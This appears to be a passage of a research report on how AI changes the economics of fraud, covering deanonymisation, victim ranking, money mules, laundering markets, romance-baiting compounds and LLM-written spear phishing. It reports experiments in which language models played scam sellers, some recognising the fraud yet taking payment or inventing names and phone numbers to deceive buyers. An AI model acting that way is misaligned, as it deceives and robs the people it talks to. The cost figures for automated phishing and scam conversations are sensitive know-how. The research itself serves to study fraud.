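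Success depended heavily on how much people had written. Using only discussion of films, the system matched 8.5% of 9,781 Reddit users at 90% precision. It matched 3% of users who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Matching was also harder in larger pools. At 90% precision, the share of LinkedIn pages matched fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. The researchers extended the trend to estimate 27% for 100 million candidates, but nobody has tested a pool of that size.

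Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests may overstate how many people an attacker could identify, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to ordinary accounts. Even if it does, fewer correct identifications would bring precision below 90%. If the agent named only 10% of ordinary users correctly and still named 7% wrongly, about 59% of its answers would be right. An attacker could accept only the most confident matches. The researchers estimate that their system would then identify about 9% of true matches at 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match to find.

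Linking a pseudonym to a real identity matters when a person has revealed something under the pseudonym that an offender could not learn from their public identity, such as a large holding of cryptocurrency. It matters less for most fraud, because offenders can already buy lists of victims' names and telephone numbers cheaply.

Cost also limits profiling. In the previous section's worked example, even a very accurate score was worth at most 22 cents a person, so profiling everyone at $1 to $4 each would lose money. With the same density and the call centres' average takings of $8,350 a victim, perfect knowledge would be worth up to $8.35 a person before wages, and profiling might be profitable, but no real ranking comes close to perfect. At these prices, an offender would do better to profile people whom a cheaper source has already singled out. The limit will probably loosen, because the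 cost of running a model of a given ability has tended to fall.

### What they own

Inference uses the collected text to guess facts such as age, city, occupation and income. Lermen and colleagues cite AutoProfiler (2025), a system of four cooperating AI agents that reportedly extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy. These scores are averages over many attributes, and the ones that models get right most often are not the ones a thief most needs. In the tests described earlier, models were less accurate on income than on other attributes.

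Successful linking can improve on this, since a LinkedIn page gives a job title and an employer, which narrow down a salary considerably. But salary is a poor guide to savings, and no guide to whether the owner can withdraw them in an afternoon.

The stolen Coinbase records contained account balances, which are far better evidence of wealth than anything a model has so far inferred from a person's posts. AI may therefore help offenders identify wealthy victims mainly by making stolen data easier to use, for example by matching a leaked balance to a current address, rather than by guessing who is wealthy. Lermen and colleagues show that matching works well when both sources contain plenty of detail, but they did not test it on leaked financial records.

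### Whether they would pay

Ranking uses the information from the earlier steps to order people by expected profit. To do this well, an offender needs to know how earlier attempts turned out. In the identification tests, the researchers knew the right answers, so they could check whether the highest-ranked matches were the likeliest to be correct. Even so, the best ranking method varied. Having a model compare proposed matches with one another greatly improved the results on Reddit comment histories. On film discussions, however, this method identified only 3.6% of users at 90% precision, while using a stronger model's own confidence scores identified 8.7%.

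No public test of this kind exists for fraud victims, and the survey research described earlier gives little reason to expect that a model could identify likely victims from their posts. The strongest evidence that anyone can rank people by susceptibility still comes from the list trade. Macromark and Epsilon ranked people using records of who had sent money in response to which letter, without needing to understand anyone's personality.

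A large call-centre network could train a model on its own victims, much as Epsilon did, and use a language model to add details from calls and messages that older software could not read.

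## The limits that better targeting leaves in place

A fraud network with an excellent ranking of potential victims would still need people to telephone them and a way to get the money out of the banking system. The value of the ranking depends on how much of the network's total costs previously went to targeting.

### How much cheaper the whole crime becomes

Let σ be the share of the cost of a completed crime that goes on targeting. If targeting becomes k times cheaper and nothing else changes, the total cost falls from 1 to

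1 − σ(1 − 1/k)

Suppose AI makes targeting 100 times cheaper. If targeting was 10% of an offender's costs, the total falls only to 90.1% of what it was. If it was 80%, the total falls to 20.8%. Making targeting 1,000 times cheaper would lower either total by less than one more percentage point, because the other costs are unchanged. Computer engineers use the same arithmetic, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program will run when one part of it speeds up.

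Most real offenders probably fall between these cases. The burglar in the first section spent $300 on searching and faced an expected punishment of $400, so targeting made up 43% of the total cost. The leaked call centres paid a $1,000 fee for each depositor. Free leads would therefore have cut the cost of each fraud by 12% if costs equalled the average takings, or by 24% if they were half the takings.

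The effect of a lower cost on the number of crimes depends on the elasticity, which measures how strongly offenders respond to cost. With an elasticity of 1, halving the cost doubles the number of crimes. In general, the number of crimes is multiplied by the ratio of the old cost to the new, raised to the power of the elasticity. The table assumes that the cost of targeting falls to one-hundredth of its old level.

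| Targeting's share of the cost | New total cost | Crimes, elasticity 0.5 | Crimes, elasticity 1 | Crimes, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.1% | 1.05 times as many | 1.11 times | 1.23 times |
| 80% | 20.8% | 2.2 times as many | 4.8 times | 23 times |

The right elasticity for most of these crimes is unknown. The studies Becker cited measured how offenders respond to punishment, and their response to easier searching could be quite different. Still, if σ is small, the effect is modest whatever the elasticity, but if σ is large, it could be almost any size.

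The formula can also understate the benefit to offenders. When targeting gets cheaper, they may do more of it. Better sorting also reduces the effort they waste on people who yield nothing. In the worked example of a million people, the offender wasted about $208 per victim with an AUC of 0.9 and about $68 with an AUC of 0.99.

### When one input is in fixed supply

An elasticity makes sense only if offenders can buy more of everything they need at roughly the current price. If the supply of money mules, the people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on, is fixed, offenders with more victims than they can use will bid up the price of mules until it cancels out what they saved on targeting. The number of completed thefts stays the same, and the savings go to whoever controls the mules.

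In the worked example, a score with an AUC of 0.9 led the offender to 105 viable people and 1,090 others. Suppose a new million people appear every month but the offender can cash out only 50 thefts a month. More than half of the 105 are then surplus, so a sensible offender would raise the cut-off until only 50 viable people and about 270 others remained. At $400 from each victim and $20 wasted on each of the others, the profit is about $14,600 a month.

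Improving the AUC to 0.99 would have raised the number of victims from 105 to 676 without the cap, but with the cap it stays at 50. The better score picks out those 50 and almost nobody else, so almost nothing is wasted and the profit rises to nearly $20,000.

The offender may also be able to choose richer victims. Suppose half of the viable people would yield $600 and the other half $200, so the average is still $400. If the score could distinguish them, the offender could fill all 50 places with $600 victims and make $30,000, raising victims' losses by about half. Losses would rise this way only if the cap is on the number of thefts. If mules can move only a fixed sum each month before the banks notice, an offender who chooses richer victims would rob fewer people but take the same total.

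Better sorting also makes each mule more valuable. With the weaker score, finding a 51st victim means attacking about ten other people, so the offender would pay up to about $200 to cash out one more theft. With the better score, the figure is nearly $400. If higher pay attracts more mules, the cap will rise and better targeting will produce more victims, though more slowly than the formula implies.

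The limiting stage can be found by testing whether an offender given twice as much of some input for free would complete more crimes. Outsiders can rarely run that test, but unused stock should pile up just before the limiting stage, and whoever controls that stage should get most of the money.

### Stolen passwords and money mules

Both signs appear in the theft of bank passwords. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016), which draws on evidence from 2010 and earlier, starts with a US rule that limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised transfers to $50 if they report the loss promptly. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly and without trace, any customer could send their savings to a second account of their own, claim to be a victim and be reimbursed by the bank. Banks would not survive this, so they must be able to reverse transfers that need only a password.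 For irreversible transfers they require more, such as a visit to a branch, identification and a signature.

A thief with only a password can therefore move the money but needs a mule to keep it. In one example, the thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to a mule who believes the work is a real job. The mule keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 abroad. When the victim notices, the bank takes the $9,000 back from the mule and returns it to the victim, leaving the mule $8,100 in debt. The thief still has the $8,100, so the loss falls on the mule, or on the mule's bank if the mule cannot pay.

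Thieves had far more stolen passwords than money mules. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) cites researchers who found 8,310 bank passwords in ten days of watching a single network of infected computers, a rate of about 300,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who reported interviewing more than 150 mules, found that most handled one transfer, worth slightly less than $10,000 to the thieves. Using all the passwords from that one network would therefore have taken some 300,000 mules a year. Cisco estimated that stolen passwords might outnumber the available mule capacity by as much as 10,000 to one.

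Prices suggest the same thing. Sellers asked at most about 5% of an account's balance for its password, leaving the other 95% to whoever could withdraw the money. Herley later noted that access to a thousand infected computers sold for only $100 to $180. Thieves also did not concentrate on the institutions with the most money. The four largest US financial firms each managed more than $800 billion, but together they attracted less than 1% of phishing attacks in 2007. PayPal, which lets strangers pay one another, was the target of 40% of phishing sites.

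The price evidence is the weakest part of the argument. Florêncio and Herley point out that the prices came from anonymous advertisements, that cheating was common and that nobody had reported seeing a sale go through. Buyers who expect cheating will offer very little even for a password that works. There is better evidence that stolen money is hard to keep. In five thefts from businesses and a charity that Krebs documented, banks blocked or recovered about $4 million of the $5 million taken.

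According to jabenninghoff (2012), in *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, Krebs objected to the claim that mules are the real victims. He argued that the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses, which are liable for their losses. That affects who bears the losses, but thieves who rob businesses still need mules.

Florêncio and Herley concluded that if the supply of mules limits fraud, a small reduction in stolen passwords would not reduce fraud at all. By the same reasoning, an AI system that stole more passwords or picked out richer account holders would add few thefts. Their argument covers only US consumers' bank accounts, and it applies only partly to scams in which the victim sends the money. A victim who was fooled into paying may not complain for weeks, and the rule on unauthorised transfers may not cover the payment. The offender still needs an account to receive the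 money, but can use it for longer.

### The banks behind spam

Sellers of goods advertised by spam also depended on a scarce service, a bank that would accept card payments for them. Most of this trade is not predatory, because the buyer wants the pills or the imitation watch. Researchers ordered goods from these sellers and recorded which banks took the money. They obtained payment details for 76 purchases, which involved only 13 banks. Three of these banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for 95% of spam-advertised products, according to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011).

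Sellers could replace almost everything else quickly. Domain names cost less than a dollar each in bulk, thousands of companies rented out web hosting, and suppliers of the goods seemed plentiful. But opening a new account to take card payments required days or weeks of checks, and the researchers found no middleman who would provide one in under five days. During the four months that the researchers kept ordering, many sellers stayed with the same banks. Those that switched mostly moved to others already among the 13, and only one new bank appeared.

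Virus Bulletin warned against concluding that closing three banks would end spam. Spammers had recovered from major setbacks before, and much spam does not sell anything directly. Sellers' slowness to switch banks is better evidence of a bottleneck than their concentration at a few banks, because a seller may use a popular bank merely for convenience. But it does not show how fast sellers would have found new banks if the card companies had forced them to.

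### What launderers charge now

Moving stolen money has since become a service with something like a market price. A New York Times investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted in 2025, used internal documents from Huione, a Cambodian financial conglomerate, and interviews with scammers and launderers. A matchmaker connects the scammer with mules and typically takes 15% of the proceeds of a US scam, which covers both the matchmaker and the mules. If the victim sends $40,000, the scammer receives $34,000. Laundering costs more for scammers who impersonate officials because their victims are more likely to alert the police or their bank.

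In China, where the authorities have arrested thousands of people and frozen large sums since 2020, launderers charge up to 60%. At that rate, the scammer in the example would keep $16,000. In Herley's model, higher laundering fees require more accurate targeting. If pursuing one person costs $1,000, an offender breaks even when about one target in 34 pays if the fee is 15%, but needs one in 16 if it is 60%.

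At 15%, the call centres would pay about $1,250 to launder the average takings from a victim, more than the $1,000 they paid for the lead. That rate is still far below the 95% that went to people who could empty a bank account. Laundering may have become cheaper, but much of the gap probably reflects the difference between a theft that the bank will reverse and a payment the victim made willingly.

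Chinese-language networks can charge little for laundering because it is not their main source of income. China limits its citizens to converting about $50,000 a year into foreign currency, and many want more. According to FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial intelligence agency, the networks buy criminals' dollars cheaply and make most of their revenue by selling them to these people at a high rate. Its advisory is mainly about Mexican drug cartels, but it also lists fraud as a source of the money. The supply of laundering therefore depends partly on how many wealthy Chinese people want to move savings abroad, which is unrelated to how easily fraudsters find victims.

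Nobody knows precisely how large the networks are. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that they received $16.1 billion in 2025, in a report whose text appeared in Asia Times. A rival firm, TRM Labs, found more than $100 billion, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory Open Source Reporting on Risks Posed by Digital Assets*. Banks reported about $312 billion in suspicious transactions linked to such networks from 2020 to 2024, according to a FinCEN analysis, though some of those transactions may have been innocent.

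Chainalysis estimates that total laundering through cryptocurrency grew from $10 billion in 2020 to more than $82 billion in 2025. Some of that growth may come from better detection, but the increase is hard to reconcile with a fixed supply of laundering services. For a large fraud group with good contacts, cashing out now seems to be more of a fee than a limit on how much it can steal.

The supply of money mules still limits how fast criminals can launder money. Chainalysis found that mules work largely by hand, using their own bank accounts or digital wallets, and one advertisement offered same-day service only if mules were available. Money mule networks took 1,277 days from their first receipts to handle $1 billion in total. Services that sell tainted cryptocurrency, sometimes at a discount of 10% to 20%, took only 236 days, and several have automated the exchange. Reliance on mules cannot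 be the only thing that slows growth, though, because services that mix and swap cryptocurrency took 1,790 days.

Criminals have also found ways to trust one another. In 2011, Florêncio and Herley thought that cheating made underground markets nearly useless because nobody could enforce a deal. Huione's marketplace required matchmakers and mules to leave a deposit. If they ran off with a scammer's money, the scammer received the deposit.

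### Faster payments, stablecoins and bank controls

Instant payments weaken one of the protections that limited the use of mule accounts. Under the rules Florêncio and Herley described, a US bank could take two business days to release an electronic payment, and longer if the account was new. Payment systems in many countries now deliver money within seconds. That leaves less time to stop a payment and may let offenders use an account several times before a bank freezes it. If five thefts can go through each account instead of one, the offender needs a fifth as many accounts.

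Accounts can also handle far more money than Krebs's mules did. Daren Li, who pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering, ran a syndicate that used 74 US shell companies to launder nearly $80 million, according to the New York Times investigation. That is more than $1 million per company, over 100 times what a typical mule handled in 2010. A fraud specialist at Chainalysis told the newspaper AI has made it easier to create the fake identities that some mules use to open accounts. This could matter more than better targeting because it would ease the limiting stage.

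Stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value, usually one US dollar each, have made it easier to move the money once it leaves a bank. Chainalysis found that they made up 84% of illicit cryptocurrency transactions by volume in 2025, according to *Targeted report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) by FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. However, the company that issues a stablecoin can often freeze it.

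How much this helps depends on the stablecoin issuer. In September 2026 the US government seized $52.8 million from 52 cryptocurrency wallets connected to Xinbi, a marketplace that took over much of Huione's trade after Huione's marketplace closed. Tether, the largest issuer, cooperated, according to *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026). *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say* (Woodman, 2026) reports that police in Wisconsin and New York accused another issuer, Circle, of refusing to help recover victims' money even under court orders.

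Xinbi had processed at least $24 billion, so the seizure came to about 0.2% of its past business. Its administrators responded by announcing a move to a stablecoin that is harder to seize. Some criminal networks have developed their own stablecoins, according to AML Intelligence (2026). But a new coin is useful only if somebody will exchange it for ordinary money. The US also imposed sanctions on Xinbi, and an analyst who helped with the seizure expected rebuilding to be very difficult.

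Chainalysis found that Huione's vendors carried on through other marketplaces without interruption after Telegram removed some of Huione's accounts. Uneven regulation across countries helps them do this. AML Intelligence reported that, as of April 2026, only 51 of the 149 jurisdictions FATF had assessed (34%) were largely compliant with its cryptocurrency standards, up from 29% a year earlier.

Banks may be better placed to stop the money before it becomes cryptocurrency. A FinCEN analysis found that victims of cryptocurrency investment scams often reveal the fraud by how they raise the money, according to PYMNTS's *FinCEN Says Stopping Crypto Scams Means Catching How Customers Fund Them* (2026). Checking for these signs could partly offset better targeting. Someone with large savings is a more attractive victim, but emptying those savings involves larger and more unusual transactions than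 sending a few hundred dollars. If banks act on those transactions, offenders will have the most trouble getting money from the victims they most want to target.

### Labour, skill, physical presence and arrest

Labour is the next constraint for any fraud that depends on conversation. Herley pointed out that even if there were two million online criminals, about a third as many as there were software developers, internet users would outnumber them 1,000 to one. An offender who spends weeks on each victim can reach very few of those users. Scam compounds deal with this by constantly bringing in new workers, many of them through trafficking. Language models can now do some of the talking, which could raise the number of victims in a way that a better list of prospects mostly cannot.

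Skill is becoming easier to buy. By September 2026, Xinbi had more than 4,600 vendors of criminal services, including sellers of stolen personal data and deepfake technology, according to Reddick. A fraudster who cannot build a convincing investment website can pay a developer to do it. Beginners with enough money can therefore use methods that once required experience.

Software does much less to remove the need to be somewhere in person. A burglar has to reach the house, and Herley noted that getting physically close to a million people costs far more than getting close to one. Even launderers have to travel at times, and Chainalysis quoted one vendor's advertisement that added a surcharge of 30,000 yuan, about $4,220, for long-distance trips. That is half of what the average call-centre victim lost, so the service would make sense only for large sums.

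The New York Times found that mules run the highest risk of getting caught, and advertisements seen by Chainalysis warned recruits that they would bear all the legal consequences. Investigators who pose as victims can also expose mule accounts. Scammers are in effect paying mules to take most of the risk that Becker's model assigns to the offender, and they have to pay more as enforcement increases. Even so, the Times found that joint arrests by the Chinese and Cambodian authorities, mostly of lower-level criminals, had not noticeably reduced the industry.

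## Romance, investment and advance-fee fraud

Some frauds take weeks of conversation with each victim. In romance-baiting, also called pig butchering, a stranger befriends or courts somebody online and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. Much of this work happens in compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal groups force trafficked people to write the messages. An advance-fee fraud, such as the Nigerian letter, is often simpler. The victim pays a fee for something that never arrives.

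Fraudsters can profit from long conversations because the losses are so large. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded $8.6 billion of investment-fraud losses in 2025, more than for any other type of crime. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports 72,984 complaints, so the average reported loss was about $118,000. That is 14 times the average at the leaked call centres, though people who lose a few hundred dollars may not complain.

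### Victims who sort themselves

Complete transcripts of these frauds are rare. To collect some, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues built the system described in *Victim as a Service* (2025), in which a language model poses as a victim on social media and waits for a fraudster to write. In one conversation the model played a 53-year-old software engineer named Jason. A stranger claiming to be a Ukrainian beautician praised his posts and, five days later, asked to move to a private messaging app. For the next five days they chatted about meals, exercise and sleep, and the stranger brought up Bitcoin. The stranger then asked about Jason's cryptocurrency account and on the twelfth day pressed him to install a fake trading app. The researchers ended the conversation after 28 days without installing the app.

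The stranger who messaged Jason needed to know almost nothing about him beforehand. The first message asked for nothing, and the sender loses almost nothing when people ignore such a message. Spokoyny and colleagues think that those who reply are probably more vulnerable than average. The absurd Nigerian letter may filter people in a similar way, but a friendly greeting is believable, so more people answer and the fraudsters have to keep talking to them. Romance-baiting dates from about 2016, years before language models could hold a convincing conversation, so the fraudsters relied on cheap human labour.

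People who reply to a scammer supply the information used to select them. A trafficking survivor interviewed for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) said that workers had to find out each person's job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, and that the team then decided whether to continue. Workers dropped people who had little money, rarely answered or kept expressing doubts. Much of the targeting in this fraud therefore happens during the conversation and takes up workers' time. A better initial list of targets would shorten the early chat somewhat, but not the weeks workers spend winning the trust of those who stay.

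Fraudsters do not always drop weak prospects, either. Jason told the stranger that he held a little over $300 in bitcoin, and the stranger still pushed the trading app. As a software engineer, Jason might have had savings elsewhere, but the stranger had no evidence of them.

### The people who do the talking

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 had done low-level work, most of them as trafficking victims, and 30 had held other positions, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and took notes instead of recording the interviews. Two researchers independently coded a shared set of interviews and largely agreed. The team spoke only to people who had reached safety, so the sample excludes workers still trapped in the compounds.

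The study found that 87% of the workers in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar handled the opening and trust-building conversations. The other 13% extracted the money, managed the workers, laundered the proceeds and ran the technology. The researchers reconstructed the division from floor plans sketched by survivors and staffing figures confirmed by its personnel staff. Other divisions may be organised differently.

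If conversation's share of the division's costs equalled its share of the staff, making it 100 times cheaper would cut the total cost to about 14% of what it was, by the formula in the previous section. The real saving is probably smaller, because coerced workers cost little and launderers take a substantial cut.

From late 2024 the researchers asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in that period said that workers used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to polish drafts, suggest replies to victims and translate messages, which let them write to people in Arabic, Portuguese or French. Most insiders also described the use of face-swapping software for brief video calls. Fewer than 35% mentioned attempts to go further, such as one worker using a model to keep up several conversations at once. Nobody described a model running the whole trust-building stage, let alone a whole fraud.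 The insiders said this was mainly because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a commercial model.

### Whether a model can win trust and money

Gressel and colleagues then tested the trust-building stage on 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community. Another ten dropped out before the end. Each volunteer exchanged text messages with two partners for seven days, believing that both were people. One was a person with six hours of training, and the other was a program built on two language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46%) agreed to the program's request and about four (18%) to the person's. Volunteers also reported trusting the program more, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007).

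Six extra installations are weak evidence, and the two partners recommended different apps. The trained staff also lacked a fraudster's months of practice and a trafficked worker's fear of punishment. Volunteers had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment cannot show how many would have answered a stranger. It does show that models now well out of date could pass as human for a week. Some volunteers had doubts during the week, but nearly all of them dismissed their suspicions. Only after the researchers revealed that one partner was a machine could 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identify which one.

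*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which 18 canvassers from a British fundraising company competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children in text chats. Afterwards the participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than a control group, and those who had talked to the model gave about 21p more. When participants got another chance to donate four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect.

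Giving a charity part of a £1 bonus is very different from sending savings to a stranger. The model's advantage may also depend on how much it writes. In the same researchers' experiments on political opinions, models made far more factual claims than people did, and the models' lead over coached competitive debaters disappeared when they had to write at human speed and length. A fraudster's model would face a similar limit if it had to pass for a person typing on a phone. The program in Gressel's experiment wrote short messages after realistic delays and still won more trust, probably because it was so attentive. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that participants felt lied to about as often when a persuader's claims were accurate as when they were false. That would help a fraudster more than a charity.

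A model only has to match workers at a lower price to replace them. The best evidence on price comes from *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), which tested a small advance-fee fraud. Ten current models played a seller who offers free garden furniture and asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance. Each held 30 conversations with each of four simulated buyers, ranging from credulous to guarded. The buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), usually by the third exchange. The conversations cost $18.12 in total, or about 2.5 cents per payment.

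Models differed greatly in how readily they took part in the scam. One refused every time, and another warned the buyer in nearly half of its conversations. In 188 conversations the seller agreed to payment on delivery, so the buyer was safe. In 133 others the seller recognised the scam in its reasoning or messages and took the money anyway.

The guarded buyer, who wanted evidence of a real person who could be found again, paid in 21% of the conversations in which the model went along with the fraud, while the other three buyers paid in 87% to 92%. Some sellers got the guarded buyer to pay by inventing names and telephone numbers.

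These percentages are a poor guide to how people would behave. The same model played both sides, so a high payment rate may reflect a skilful seller or a gullible buyer. Squire also wrote all four buyers to want the furniture and told them they were in a simulation. The cost figure is more reliable, since it depends mainly on the length of the conversation and the price of the model.

### When conversation costs almost nothing

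When conversations are cheap, fraudsters can profit from pursuing much weaker prospects. Squire's conversations cost about 1.5 cents each, counting both sides. At that price, a fraudster who talks to everyone who replies breaks even if about one in 4,600 pays the $70. If the fraudster used a worker whose time cost $2 per conversation, one in 35 would have to pay.

Sorting people also becomes less valuable. The table uses the earlier example of a million people, of whom 1,000 are viable and bring a net gain of $400 each. It compares pursuing everyone with pursuing the most profitable selection when the AUC is 0.9.

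| Cost of one conversation | Pursuing everyone | Pursuing the best selection |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | Loss of $19.6 million | Profit of $20,300 |
| $2 | Loss of $1.6 million | Profit of $130,200 |
| 2 cents | Profit of $380,000 | Profit of $382,500 |

When a conversation costs $20, the fraud is profitable only if the fraudster sorts targets well. Pursuing everyone becomes profitable once a conversation costs less than about 40 cents. At two cents, sorting adds less than 1% to the profit, and the most profitable selection includes about 77% of the population.

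Romance-baiting needs far longer conversations than a furniture sale. At Squire's prices, 1,000 exchanges would cost roughly $5, or more if the model had to reread a long history each time. But the cost grows only while the target keeps replying, and most people never reply. A person with a one-in-500 chance of losing $5,000 is worth $10 on average to the fraudster. That would not pay for weeks of a worker's time, but it would cover a $5 conversation with a model. Compounds now drop people who have little money or take too long to convince. With a model, these people would be worth keeping, so they would lose some of the protection they get from being unprofitable.

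### What stays scarce

The opposing view is that fraudsters must still be selective about their targets, because talking to victims was only one of the things that limited them. Squire points out that a marketplace fraud also needs a real listing, an account that survives moderation and a way to move the money. Hackenburg and colleagues expect platforms to tighten identity checks as AI improves, so a persuasive model may not reach its potential victims.

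A fraudster's accounts can easily cost more than the conversations held through them. Gressel and colleagues report that compounds often set up profiles with identity documents bought for $70 to $100. Suppose a marketplace account needed an $85 document and the platform closed it after 50 conversations. The account would add $1.70 to each conversation, more than 100 times what the conversation itself costs. The fraudster in Squire's example would then need one payer in 41, little better than with the $2 worker. An $85 document would hardly matter to a romance-baiting fraud that takes tens of thousands of dollars from a victim.

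Blocked accounts also limit how many people a fraudster can contact, which makes sorting valuable again. Suppose the fraudster in the table can reach only 10,000 of the million people. Choosing them at random would reach about ten viable people, while choosing them with a score that has an AUC of 0.9 would reach about 300. Even an AUC of 0.61, about as weak as the survey-based predictions described earlier, would reach about 27. That score was useless when a conversation cost $20, but at two cents it nearly triples the number of victims. Cheap conversation could therefore make poor rankings profitable, as long as something else limits the number of approaches.

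Compounds may also run short of people who can get victims to send money. Insiders consistently told Gressel and colleagues that senior specialists handle this stage, because a mistake can waste weeks of preparation, and the researchers expect people to keep doing it. If models bring in more victims than the specialists can handle, managers will choose the richest, as they would with a shortage of money mules. The donation experiment gives some reason to doubt that this stage requires a person, but nobody has shown that a model can do it when somebody's savings are at stake.

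For small advance-fee frauds, the cost of accounts probably matters most, and buyers who answer a listing have already selected themselves. Large investment frauds can easily pay for accounts, but they are limited by the supply of specialists and by how much money they can launder, so they still gain from choosing richer victims.

### Older people and past victims

Lists are most useful to fraudsters when a few targets are worth far more than the rest and cheap data can identify them. Older people partly fit this description. Americans aged 62 to 80 hold about 51% of the country's wealth (Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*), and age is one of the most common facts on marketing lists.

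People aged 60 and over filed 201,000 complaints with the FBI in 2025 and lost nearly $7.75 billion, about 37% of all reported losses, according to CyberScoop. Their losses rose about 60% from 2024, according to AARP's *New FBI Report*. In the Federal Trade Commission's separate count, the same age group reported losing about $3 billion, up from $600 million in 2020. Part of the gap arises because only about 46% of the fraud reports in the commission's database give an age (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*).

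According to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026), 6% of older victims lost $100,000 or more each, and together they lost 70% of the reported $3 billion. Their average loss was about $310,000, compared with about $7,800 for the other victims. Reports of losses above $100,000 rose from 1,136 in 2020 to 6,769 in 2025.

Better target selection would produce this pattern, but so would longer conversations or easier ways to send large sums. Reported losses among older people rose from $600 million to $1.6 billion between 2020 and 2022, before fraudsters had capable chatbots, and grew more slowly over the next three years.

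The commission estimates that older people's true losses in 2025 were between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion. The range is wide because under-reporting, "particularly when losses are high, is not well understood," according to its report.

Fraudsters' own records avoid this problem. The National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers’ Own Records* (2025) describes four databases that US postal inspectors seized from mail frauds run between 1999 and 2018. The databases listed 1.38 million people who had paid, 62% of them more than once. Fewer than one in ten paid more than 20 times, but they supplied 62% of the revenue. They lost $1,771 each on average, about 17 times the average of about $104 for everyone else.

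Age predicted repeat payments much less strongly. *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024), an analysis of the same kind of records, found that victims in their 70s and 80s were 9% more likely to pay again than those in their 50s. The databases include only people who paid, so they cannot show whether older people were easier to deceive or received more letters.

A fraudster can see who pays often without AI. Automated conversation matters more for the other people on the list. On average, the second payment came 201 days after the first, while the most frequent payers eventually sent money about every 20 days. A caller with limited time would concentrate on the frequent payers, but a model could also keep contacting the 38% who had paid only once.

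Many past victims already hear from fraudsters who offer to get their money back. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the FBI received more than 10,500 complaints about these recovery scams in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion. That is about $133,000 per complaint, although some people may have included what they lost in the original fraud. Some people who have lost large sums have nothing left, so fraudsters would still need to sort a list of past victims to find those with money.

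## Personalised phishing and payment fraud

Spear phishers write a deceptive message for one recipient using information about that person, usually to get them to click a link and type in a password. They do most of their work before the victim responds, whereas romance and investment fraudsters do most of theirs afterwards. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes spear phishing by hand as slow, because the attacker has to research the target and understand the target's language and computer systems.

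For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues timed themselves preparing spear phishing emails for only four targets. They spent about 23 minutes gathering information on each person and 10 minutes writing each email, or about 34 minutes in all. At the average US wage of $34.55 an hour, each email cost about $19.

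That cost confined spear phishing to valuable targets. If 54% of recipients click and 2.35% of clicks lead to a theft, as the researchers assumed in one calculation, only about one email in 79 makes money, and the average theft has to bring in more than $1,500 to cover the cost. Most people's email accounts are worth far less to a thief, but access to a company's finance department can be worth far more. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, cite figures from the security company Barracuda Networks that link spear phishing to 66% of data breaches, although it makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails.

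Heiding and colleagues' AI system did the same research and writing for about four cents an email. They added one cent for web domains, because spam filters start to block a domain after about 100 emails. At five cents an email, the average theft would have to bring in only about $4 to cover the cost.

### The experiment behind most of the claims

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people through university email lists and flyers at universities. The participants gave their affiliation and main field of work, and the researchers told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Each person then received one of four kinds of email.

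| Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Generic message advertising a paid research workshop | 12% (3 of 26) |
| Invitation to join research projects, written by human experts | 54% (13 of 24) |
| Written by AI from a profile of the recipient | 54% (14 of 26) |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% (14 of 25) |

The gap between the generic email and the others is probably too large to be due to chance, but the match between the AI and the experts is much less certain. Only 26 people received the automated emails, so the true rate for those emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%.

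The expert emails were also an odd benchmark. All 24 recipients got the same message, which would have suited almost anybody at a university. A formatting mistake turned much of the text into a link in 11 of the copies. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13.

An email that used no research on individuals did as well as emails based on individual profiles, perhaps because knowing that the recipients were students and researchers was enough. The generic email also asked for $320, while the others offered a place on a research project, so a more attractive offer may explain part of the gap.

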